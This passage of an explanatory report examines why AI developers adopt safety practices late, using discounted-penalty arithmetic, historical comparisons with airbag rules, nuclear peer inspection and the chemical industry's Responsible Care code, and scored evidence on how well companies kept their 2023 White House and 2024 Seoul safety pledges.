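# How AI developers come to adopt safety practices when the incentives act late

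## Why incentives reach AI developers late

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence can lower the risk from their systems through measures such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft, or letting outsiders inspect their work. These measures require money and time immediately, while the penalties for skipping them, such as fines, lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation, tend to come months or years later, if at all. The *incentive delay* is the time between a developer's choice about such a measure and the resulting reward or penalty. It gives even a well-meaning company a reason to put the measure off.

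### The developers and the parties who can press them

Nearly all leading models come from companies. In 2025 industry produced 87 notable AI models and universities produced one, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. "Notable" is a loose label, since a model can qualify through citations or historical interest. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-off at one year behind the best systems. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades nine companies on safety: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the Chinese firms Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and France's Mistral.

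A *safety practice* is anything a developer does to lower the risk from its models. Most of the index's 37 indicators track such practices, including tests of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, bounties for finding security holes, and protection for whistleblowers. Many developers also publish a *safety framework*, a policy on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a stated danger level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, reports that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In a typical clause, the developer commits to adding security and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Most safety practices are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them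 into law.

Several outside groups can reward or punish a developer's choices. Regulators can fine it or delay a release, and courts can award damages. Investors and charitable funders can attach conditions to their money. Insurers can refuse cover, and business customers and government purchasing offices can insist on an independent audit before signing a contract. Industry bodies write shared standards. Journalists and campaigners can hurt a company's reputation without any legal power.

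Customers can reward only the safety practices they can see, even though they pay every month and so might seem the quickest of these to respond. Brundage and colleagues warn that without credible audits, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less. They add that some developers sell little to businesses, and that one, Safe Superintelligence Inc., may not prioritize external products.

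AI providers may also spend too little on safety because other firms receive part of the benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. When a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers rather than the provider's. The provider decides how much to spend on safety before it bargains over its fee, so it collects only part of the value its spending creates. It may therefore spend too little, even though competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more than would maximise the industry's profit. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. Customers would have even less information for setting a price if the risk were a rare disaster.

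### The parts of the delay

Bengio and colleagues observe that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace." A diffuse harm falls on many people, each of whom may lose too little to sue. A delayed harm appears after the company has already made money from the product. Harms are difficult to trace because the developer shares responsibility with those who built, deployed and used the application, and it remains unclear how existing liability law divides the blame. Often the victim, such as someone whose face appears in a fabricated sexual image, is not a customer and so cannot penalize the company by cancelling a subscription.

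Law can supply the missing penalty, but it brings waiting times of its own, and these add up.

Major laws take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve from month to month, so a rule can be out of date by the time it takes effect. For example, some rules use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models they cover. Developers have since learned to get better results by using more computing power when the model answers, which these thresholds don't count. Voluntary promises fill the gap, but they may not last long enough. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* concluded from the latest *AI Safety Index* that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

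Many rules also have a *phase-in*, a schedule that applies a requirement in steps, by date, type of product or share of output. A rule for carmakers might cover a tenth of new cars in its first year and all of them in its fourth. The European Union's AI Act has separate dates for different duties. Penalties may start later still, after a *grace period* in which a duty applies but no authority can penalise a breach. A developer that cares only about money will treat the end of the grace period as the deadline.

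After that, someone has to detect the breach. This has become harder in some respects, because the most capable systems are now also the least transparent. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models in 2025, and the developers of 80 did not publish the training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of the training data for several of their largest models. Outside checks on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks are also scarce, and Bengio and colleagues point out that no standard external audit exists. A grading body or a newspaper can publish without waiting for legislation, but it has the same difficulty detecting breaches.

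The remaining part of the delay is the time the developer needs to build the practice. A new usage policy may take a few weeks, while protection against the most capable foreign intelligence services can take years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for this protection, which a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND named SL5. The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to put this level of security in place within six months of deciding to. To have that option by 2028 or 2029, developers must plan buildings to intelligence-agency specifications years ahead. They must also approach chipmakers while new chips are still being designed, because hardware security features take years to develop.

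The *adoption lag* is the time between the announcement of an incentive and the developer's use of the practice. Part of the lag is build time, and the rest is time in which the developer could have started but did not.

### What waiting does to a penalty

Some invented figures show why a developer might wait. Suppose a safety practice costs $20 million now, and a developer that skips it runs a 30% risk of a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is then $30 million. If it were due today, adopting the practice would save the developer $10 million on average.

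Companies value a dollar next year less than a dollar today, because they could invest today's dollar. At a discount rate of 20% a year, an expected penalty of $30 million due in *t* years is worth $30 million / 1.2^*t* today.

| When the penalty falls due | Worth today | Minus the $20 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| In one year | $25.0 million | +$5.0 million |
| In two years | $20.8 million | +$0.8 million |
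| In three years | $17.4 million | −$2.6 million |
| In one year, with an even chance that the date is dropped | $12.5 million | −$7.5 million |

The practice stops paying for itself when the fine is about 2.2 years away, even though the danger and the size of the fine haven't changed. A legislature would have to raise the fine from $100 million to about $115 million to get the same developer to act on it three years ahead.

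Doubt that the deadline will hold weakens the incentive more than delay does. An even chance that legislators drop the rule halves the one-year figure from $25 million to $12.5 million, a larger loss than two extra years of waiting would cause. The penalty would have to be $160 million to make up for it. A developer facing the one-year deadline will pay for the practice only if it thinks the date is at least 80% likely to hold. Poor detection weakens the incentive in the same way. The 30% includes the chance that anyone notices, so halving that chance halves the expected penalty.

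A discount rate of 20% is high for an established company, but the people making the decision may discount the future even more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews research on why firms neglect rare accidents. Managers stay in their jobs for a few years and are judged on quarterly earnings, so they give little weight to a disaster that would probably happen after they leave. People also misjudge very small probabilities, either rounding them down to zero or exaggerating them. One model in that literature finds that firms take less care when they fear running out of money more than they fear a liability claim. Trout finds little sign that the major AI developers are too poor to pay for the damage they might do, which suggests that short horizons and competition matter more in their case. Insurance is one possible remedy, because a premium turns part of a large,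 uncertain future loss into a regular expense now.

The arithmetic above assumes that the developer must spend the $20 million today or never. If a team could finish the practice in a few weeks, the developer can also wait until just before the deadline. When the deadline is two years away, spending $20 million then costs about $14 million in today's money. Waiting saves about $6 million, and the rule may disappear in the meantime.

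If a practice takes two years to build and a firm deadline is two years away, work has to start now, and the penalty is still just large enough to justify it. A distant deadline can therefore prompt immediate work, provided the practice is slow to build and the developer believes the deadline will hold. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar argument about security for 2028 or 2029, which they say "requires starting now", though their date is a target with no penalty attached. Doubt about a deadline discourages these slow practices most, because a developer that starts early will already have spent the money if the deadline is postponed.

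*Early compliance* means adopting a practice before the law requires it or anyone can penalise its absence. AI developers show signs of it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing is consistent with the deadlines having caused this, but does not prove it.

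### Paper and conduct

Publishing a new framework, however, is *adoption on paper*, as is publishing any policy or promise. *Adoption in conduct* means a change in what the developer does that outsiders can observe or check. The institute's reviewers found that the new frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers judged that the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism.

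Developers tend to write safety policies before they change their practices, and the invented figures illustrate a possible reason. If a policy document costs $1 million and is enough to avoid the penalty, it pays for itself in all four cases, including the one where the rule may vanish. The $20 million practice does so in only two. A weak or doubtful incentive can therefore lead a developer to produce documents and nothing else. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the term "safety washing" for companies that publicise commitments while they cut corners on testing. But a developer may also publish a plan in good faith and then find it hard to carry out. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

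### Rivals

When developers compete, a safety practice can be worthwhile for the industry as a whole but not for any single company. This is a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. In Grey and Segerie's account of how this happens in AI, one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner and improves its position at the others' expense. The others then cut theirs to catch up. They all end up roughly where they started, but with less safety than any of them wanted.

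The same problem applies to reputation. Trout argues that an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, could devastate the whole sector, including firms that had no part in it. Suppose each of five developers can spend $20 million on a safety practice that would spare the industry $50 million in expected losses, shared equally. A developer that acts alone spends $20 million to save itself $10 million. If all five act, each spends $20 million and saves $50 million. All five would prefer that everyone act, but none has a financial reason to go first.

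Drug companies also compete hard, but they rarely race to cut safety. Grey and Segerie attribute this to approval rules, liability and the loss of reputation that follows a bad drug, which raise the minimum safety standard for every company. AI developers have no equivalent yet. Some have instead offered a *conditional commitment*, a promise to act only if rivals do the same. (The if-then clauses in safety frameworks are different, because they depend on what the developer's own model can do.) By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all voiced support for the option of a pause in frontier development. The Future of Life Institute notes that every such call depended on companies in several countries stopping at once, on terms that all could verify. A company that makes a conditional commitment avoids being the only one to stop, but it also accepts further delay, because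 it need not change its conduct until the most reluctant of the required parties agrees.

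## Car restraints, nuclear plants and chemical makers

American carmakers, nuclear utilities and chemical companies have faced a similar problem. Each had to pay for safety well before any penalty for neglecting it, and enough years have passed to see what they did. Carmakers faced a federal regulator with a timetable. Nuclear utilities set up their own inspectors, backed by insurers and a regulator. Chemical companies wrote a code of conduct and at first let each company judge its own compliance.

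### Standard 208 and the automatic restraint

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, reported in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) that about 22,000 people a year died in the front seats of American cars in the early 1980s. Only about one occupant in eight wore a seat belt. Automatic restraints, usually airbags or belts that move into place when the door closes, protect people without their having to do anything. The government first issued a rule on them in 1970, under Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, but carmakers did not have to fit them to every new car until September 1989.

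Reversals took up much of that time, as NHTSA recounted in its *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984). In 1972 regulators approved an interlock that kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up, and in 1974 Congress overturned it. In January 1977 Transportation Secretary William Coleman got General Motors to agree to build 300,000 cars with airbags and Ford to build 140,000, in a trial meant to show the public how well airbags worked. Three insurers promised buyers 30% off their medical coverage. Five months later Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, issued a rule that made restraints compulsory, beginning with large cars and reaching all cars in the 1984 model year. The voluntary agreements released the companies if the government issued such a rule, so they dropped the trial.

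A new administration then postponed the compulsory rule in April 1981 and rescinded it that October. The rule had already displaced a voluntary programme that was due much sooner, so the country got neither. General Motors had stopped selling airbags in 1976, and no carmaker offered them to American buyers again until Mercedes-Benz did in the 1984 model year.

NHTSA justified the rescission by arguing that the rule might cost a lot and save few lives. Carmakers planned to comply with detachable automatic belts, which an occupant could unhook once and leave unhooked. In June 1983 the Supreme Court rejected this reasoning. All nine justices agreed that a weakness in detachable belts did not justify dropping the whole requirement, because NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags or belts that stay attached. Five also thought the agency had dismissed detachable belts too quickly. But carmakers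 had lost too much preparation time to meet the old date, and NHTSA suspended the requirement for a year while it wrote a new one.

Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued the new rule in July 1984, with a phase-in by share of output.

| Cars built from | Share that must have automatic restraints | Share needed if all of them have airbags |
|---|---|---|
| September 1986 (model year 1987) | 10% | 6.7% |
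| September 1987 (model year 1988) | 25% | 16.7% |
| September 1988 (model year 1989) | 40% | 26.7% |
| September 1989 (model year 1990) | 100% | 100% |

The last column reflects a bonus for better technology. During the first three years, a car that protected its driver with something other than an automatic belt counted as one and a half cars.

This kind of schedule lets the manufacturer choose which models to equip first. The manufacturer can start with cars that are due for a redesign anyway, or with those whose buyers will pay extra, and correct faults before it has to equip every car it sells. Parts suppliers get time to expand. The regulator sees how the devices perform in real crashes, and NHTSA also hoped that the public would get used to them. Adams's schedule had given manufacturers less choice because it set the order by car size. Ford had proposed a four-year trial on 5% of cars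 before a decision on a permanent rule, which Dole's department rejected as a delay. Her schedule included a similar trial, but carmakers knew from the start that they would eventually have to equip all their cars.

The bonus was too small to make airbags the cheaper way to comply. NHTSA expected automatic belts to add about $40 to the price of a car and front airbags $320, if companies made them in large numbers. At those prices, a company building 100,000 cars in the first year could comply by fitting 10,000 of them with belts for $400,000 or 6,667 with airbags for about $2.1 million. The bonus cut the airbag bill by a third, but the total was still more than five times the bill for belts. Most companies planned to use belts, according to *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005). The book draws on interviews with the officials and executives involved, but Albaum is open about having taken a side in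 the dispute. He had been an officer of an insurer that campaigned for airbags, and an insurers' institute supported the book.

Under the rule, the government would also drop the requirement for automatic restraints if states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Belt laws worked faster than automatic restraints because they covered every car on the road, not just new ones. Carmakers founded a lobbying group, Traffic Safety Now, to get belt laws passed. Supporters of airbags also lobbied for belt laws, but for ones that would fail the government's conditions, for example by setting the fine below the required $25. California's legislature added a clause that would cancel its belt law if the federal government counted it towards the two-thirds. By September 1986 states with half the population had belt laws, and a federal appeals court noted that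 these laws apparently did not qualify.

Carmakers prepared for the final deadline even though, for two years, nobody knew whether it would hold. According to Albaum, they could not risk relying on enough states to act before the 1987 model year. The first step covered only 10% of cars, but it was just over two years away, and a new restraint system takes years to design. With a single date in 1989, a company could have waited much longer to see what the states did. The small early requirement seems to have partly offset the doubt about the final deadline.

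Some carmakers acted before the law required anything. Mercedes made driver's airbags standard on all its American models by the 1986 model year. Ford offered them on two of its cars for $830, a price one of its executives admitted was unattractive. At the end of 1985, the insurers' institute expected sales of at least 100,000 cars with driver's airbags in 1986, about 85,000 of them Mercedes. The coming rule was only one reason these companies acted early. Mercedes pointed to surveys of luxury-car owners, and General Motors cited customer demand when it announced airbags for some 1988 models. Ford worried about lawsuits and a reputation for building cars in which people got hurt.

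Ford also got the terms changed. In August 1985 NHTSA agreed to count a car with a driver's airbag and an ordinary passenger belt as one complying car. Early in 1986 Ford asked to keep that concession beyond the phase-in, saying it had too few engineers to both solve the remaining problems with passenger airbags and redesign its whole range by the 1990 model year.

The change lasted, though not in the form most carmakers had planned. Buyers believed airbags were safer than automatic belts, and the industry stopped opposing driver's airbags in the early 1990s, when they turned out to sell cars. Airbags then spread to Canada, Australia and much of Europe because customers there asked for them. By 2004 the government credited airbags with saving 15,000 lives since Dole's order, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years*, and belt use had risen from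 13% to 79%. Albaum thinks Dole's decision was probably the main force behind the state belt laws, in which case the carmakers' attempt to avoid automatic restraints helped to bring in those laws.

Passenger airbags also killed some children and small adults. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997) temporarily changed the standard so that manufacturers could quickly make airbags inflate less forcefully. NHTSA had foreseen in 1984 that an inflating bag might injure a child sitting too close, but judged that such cases would be few compared with the lives saved. The phase-in could do little to test that judgement. Gradual schedules produce experience only with the version of a technology that companies choose to install, and companies were planning to meet this one mainly with belts and driver's-side airbags.

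### Inspectors from the next plant

The nuclear industry acted much faster. The Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, and before the end of the year the utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). No statute or executive order required them to. According to Devanney, a blogger critical of the official regulator, the accident made the utilities realise that they were in effect one another's insurers. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, they shared the cost of a large accident at any plant. Each utility therefore had a direct financial interest in how safely the others ran their reactors.

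INPO sends teams of experienced plant operators to inspect every American nuclear plant. Devanney considers them better than the government's inspectors and says they knew where the problems were. INPO then grades each plant and presents the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. The head of a badly run utility has to sit there among peers who might one day pay for its mistakes. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney says a plant that refused inspection would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

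These arrangements make the incentives act sooner. A reactor can run badly for decades without a serious accident, but its operator gets a poor grade within months of the inspection.

INPO's inspectors had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can inspect plants itself. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* is the main study of INPO, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

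Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents, and American reactors did become more reliable in the decades after 1979, with fewer unplanned shutdowns and higher output. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the commission also tightened its requirements after the accident and operators were gaining experience anyway. INPO inspected every plant, so there are no uninspected plants for comparison. The absence of disasters is also weak evidence, because an industry can go many years without one whether or not its inspections work. INPO did survive, and it was still setting expectations for its members in 2004, when it published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*.

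### A code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so well-run companies suffered for the failings of badly run ones. In October 1989, nearly five years after Bhopal, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

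Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes described what companies should do but not what results they should achieve. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, so a company could arguably satisfy it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and submitted a report signed by its chief executive. The association could in principle expel a persistent offender, but it never did in the programme's first decade. One obstacle was competition law, which often limits how far rivals may punish one another. As early as 1994, Cunningham pointed to collective action problems in the scheme in *Policing Pollution*.

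Many chemical companies never joined the programme, so researchers had a comparison group, which the nuclear case lacks. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used a public register in which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. It included 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because these companies were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

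King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, using the size of spill that must legally be reported. This is one pound for the most toxic substances and 5,000 pounds for mild ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the most toxic counted 5,000 times as much. For each year, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit. A plant's score was positive if it emitted more than this and negative if it emitted less. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, to measure how well the company managed its plants compared with similar plants elsewhere.

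Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. In the comparison between companies, members' scores improved by 0.045 points a year less than non-members'. This difference was statistically significant but small relative to the standard deviation of yearly changes, which was 0.4. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Only companies that joined or left during the period could affect that test, and most members had belonged from the start.

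The change over time supports the same conclusion. Non-members cut their weighted emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster from 1990 onwards than in 1987–1989, while members sped up by only about 2 points. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report large reductions that had little to do with the programme.

King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen." If every company displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to pick out those with poor records, which therefore gain most from joining. They also suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it, which then cleaned up faster. Members could also have looked worse without shirking. They may have reported their emissions more fully at the beginning, which would make them look dirtier than they were, and the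 study measured only routine releases, while the codes also covered accidents and worker safety. The evidence that members improved no faster than non-members is stronger than the evidence that membership made them worse.

The industry eventually added checks by outsiders. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In the trade press, Basta called the programme's later "mandatory compliance and auditing features" remarkable for an industry under such financial strain. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal report credited his work with Lenox with a direct role in improving the programme.

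The study was probably one of several causes. Industry leaders had called the results disappointing by 1998, the association was already moving towards outside verification when the paper appeared, and the attacks of September 2001 gave chemical plants a separate reason to tighten security. Even so, about 13 years passed between the launch of the code and the security checks. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether outside checks led members to pollute less.

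### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers have an industry body too, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. It runs a safety research fund, publishes technical reports and issue briefs, and has working groups on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on security and on safety frameworks. Its original mandate included sharing information, and all the member companies signed an agreement to do so in March 2025, 20 months after the launch, as the Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

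The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information, listed in the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. Members tell one another about weaknesses in models, such as a new way to get around safeguards; threats, such as a group trying to misuse their systems; and signs that models are gaining dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons. The May 2026 brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* treats this exchange as separate from incident reporting and warns that a single scheme for both may do neither well.

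None of this work involves inspecting or grading members. The Forum can presumably expel a company that embarrasses the others, as most trade associations can, but without inspections it would have to learn of the problem from the press or from the company itself. The chemical association had a policy of expelling persistent offenders but never used it. Unlike nuclear utilities, AI developers don't share the cost of one another's accidents, so a Forum member has less reason to demand inspections of its rivals.

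According to King's essay, successful industry schemes tend to have both outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and a clear, impartial check on whether members comply, often by a third party. INPO had both, while Responsible Care began with only outside pressure. The Forum is closer to Responsible Care in its early years, although it requires less of its members, so membership does less to make a careless company look responsible.

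The Forum's main activity may work reasonably well without penalties. A developer that learns of a new attack can protect its own models, so each member gains from taking part. King and Lenox list the spread of useful practices among the ways a voluntary body can change behaviour without punishing anyone. Without penalties, it is harder to get companies to adopt measures that are expensive for them and mostly benefit everyone else, such as holding back a model that is ready to sell. Forum members score higher than other companies on keeping their pledges to governments. The Forum may have influenced them, or more careful companies may have been more likely to join. In the chemical industry, less careful companies were more likely to join the voluntary programme.

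The older cases are of limited use as a guide to AI. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, which should make agreement easier, since a large company in a small group may find it worthwhile to contribute more than its share. INPO also had few members, but regulation kept nuclear utilities from competing very hard, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers, investors and staff.

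Another difference is that AI changes faster than cars did. The 1984 car rule took five years to reach full effect, and a car from 1989 had much the same dangers as one from 1984. An AI rule phased in that slowly could be out of date before it fully applied. It is also unclear what 10% of an AI developer's output would mean. A carmaker can equip one model out of twenty, but a developer may serve most of its customers with two or three models. The developer could instead phase in a safeguard by share of users or traffic. That would allow some of the same learning but do little to prevent theft, because a thief needs only one copy of the model.

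The most important difference is that nobody has agreed on a figure for how safe an AI model is, though developers can count the tests they run and the policies they publish. Carmakers, by contrast, had to pass a crash test at 30 miles an hour, with dummies that recorded the forces on the head, chest and thighs, and chemical plants had to report their releases in pounds. King and Lenox could show the weakness of Responsible Care only because the law had required every plant to report the same numbers for years, including two years before the programme began. They warned that in many other industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible."

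## The pledges of 2023 and 2024 to governments

Before any law covered frontier AI specifically, governments asked developers for promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight broad promises, with no deadline and nobody to check them. In 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained a more concrete promise that each company would publish a safety framework before the next international AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Neither government's request came with a penalty, so a company that broke its promises risked little more than embarrassment. Ten companies signed both pledges, and their records give some evidence on whether a voluntary promise works better when it has a deadline and a result that outsiders can check.

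### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed pledges in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to start immediately and to continue until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so it covered no model on the market when it was signed. The September version applied to models more powerful than each company's best existing model.

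In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the sixteen companies had kept these promises by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage quoted from the pledge. For example, they split the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws into two indicators: whether the company ran bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws in its AI, and whether its existing bug bounty programme covered AI systems.

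A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it had done what the passage described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the pledge's vague wording.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
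| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Apply AI to problems such as climate change, and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
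| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 17% |

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with four points, or 13%.

Even the average is slightly too high, because half of the companies made no audio or image models yet received full credit for marking the output of such models. The average across the 26 indicators outside that commitment is about 47%.

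Companies scored lowest on the promise about *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Eleven companies scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three. (The paper's detailed table gives Palantir all three points, but its summary counts Palantir among the eleven. With those points, the average would be 23%.) Some of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models of their own, so the promise had little to do with their business.

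A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. But a company that offers a bounty has good reason to advertise it, because a bounty attracts reports only if people know about it. Eight companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, scored zero for rewarding outsiders, which is better evidence of a broken promise than the lower score on weights.

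The method can also score a company too generously, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse material. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies also report this to sell their models.

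The scores cannot be used to measure the pledge's effect. Unlike King and Lenox, who studied the chemical industry, Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and only once. A company that had been red-teaming its models for years would earn the same point as one that started because of the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report, perhaps after six months, what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

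Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. The first seven signatories also scored higher than the eight that followed in September, 69% to 45%. These are largely the same finding, because six of the first seven were Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business already fitted the promises better. They doubt that the two extra months mattered much, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended.

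### One document by a set date

The British government had already tried a deadline on a small scale. It encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023, as it described in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Leading companies did so, and the government announced this in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House pledge: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were Mistral, xAI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, China's Zhipu, and Abu Dhabi's G42 and Technology Innovation Institute.

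In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, each signatory promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and the company would explain in it how it planned to keep its models below them. If a company could not keep a model below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy that model. Companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why. The signatories also reaffirmed most of what the White House had asked for, again without a deadline.

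Some signatories had already met this request. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, the pledge was inspired by frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind followed in the month of the Seoul summit. The pledge could therefore lead to a first framework only from the other thirteen companies.

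Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. The British government did not update its public list until 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, noticed the new Chinese names that day.

| Date of count | Original 16 signatories with a framework | Later four with a framework |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, at signing | 3 | 0 |
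| September 2024 | 3 | 1 |
| March 2025 | 10 | 2 |
| December 2025 | 10 | 2 |

The September count comes from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The others come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and helped to popularise safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) confirms that three signatories had frameworks before they signed. The March 2025 edition (METR, 2025) came out weeks after the Paris deadline. By then Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI also had frameworks, as did Magic and Nvidia from the later group.

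xAI met the deadline only in part. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, at first marked its framework as a draft, and the company released the final version in August 2025, six months after the summit.

Eight of the twenty signatories still had not published a framework for severe risks when METR last updated the list. Six had published nothing that qualified at all: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing rules on AI, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories kept the promise, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that most of the companies that broke it were not Chinese. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting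 evidence in June 2026.

Fewer companies kept the promise under a stricter reading. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that monitors technology companies, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline and found that only six had fulfilled every part of the pledge on time. The ten that fell short included Meta and xAI, although both had published documents. The group gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was Anthropic's B−.

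### What the frameworks contain

A company can publish a safety framework by the deadline without committing to much. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from when the Seoul pledge appeared, called the pledge more real than almost any other kind of commitment. But the post also expressed concern that few people read the existing frameworks closely, so a company might publish a meaningless one without anybody noticing.

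Several groups have since read the frameworks closely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recorded which of nine elements each of the twelve frameworks contained.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
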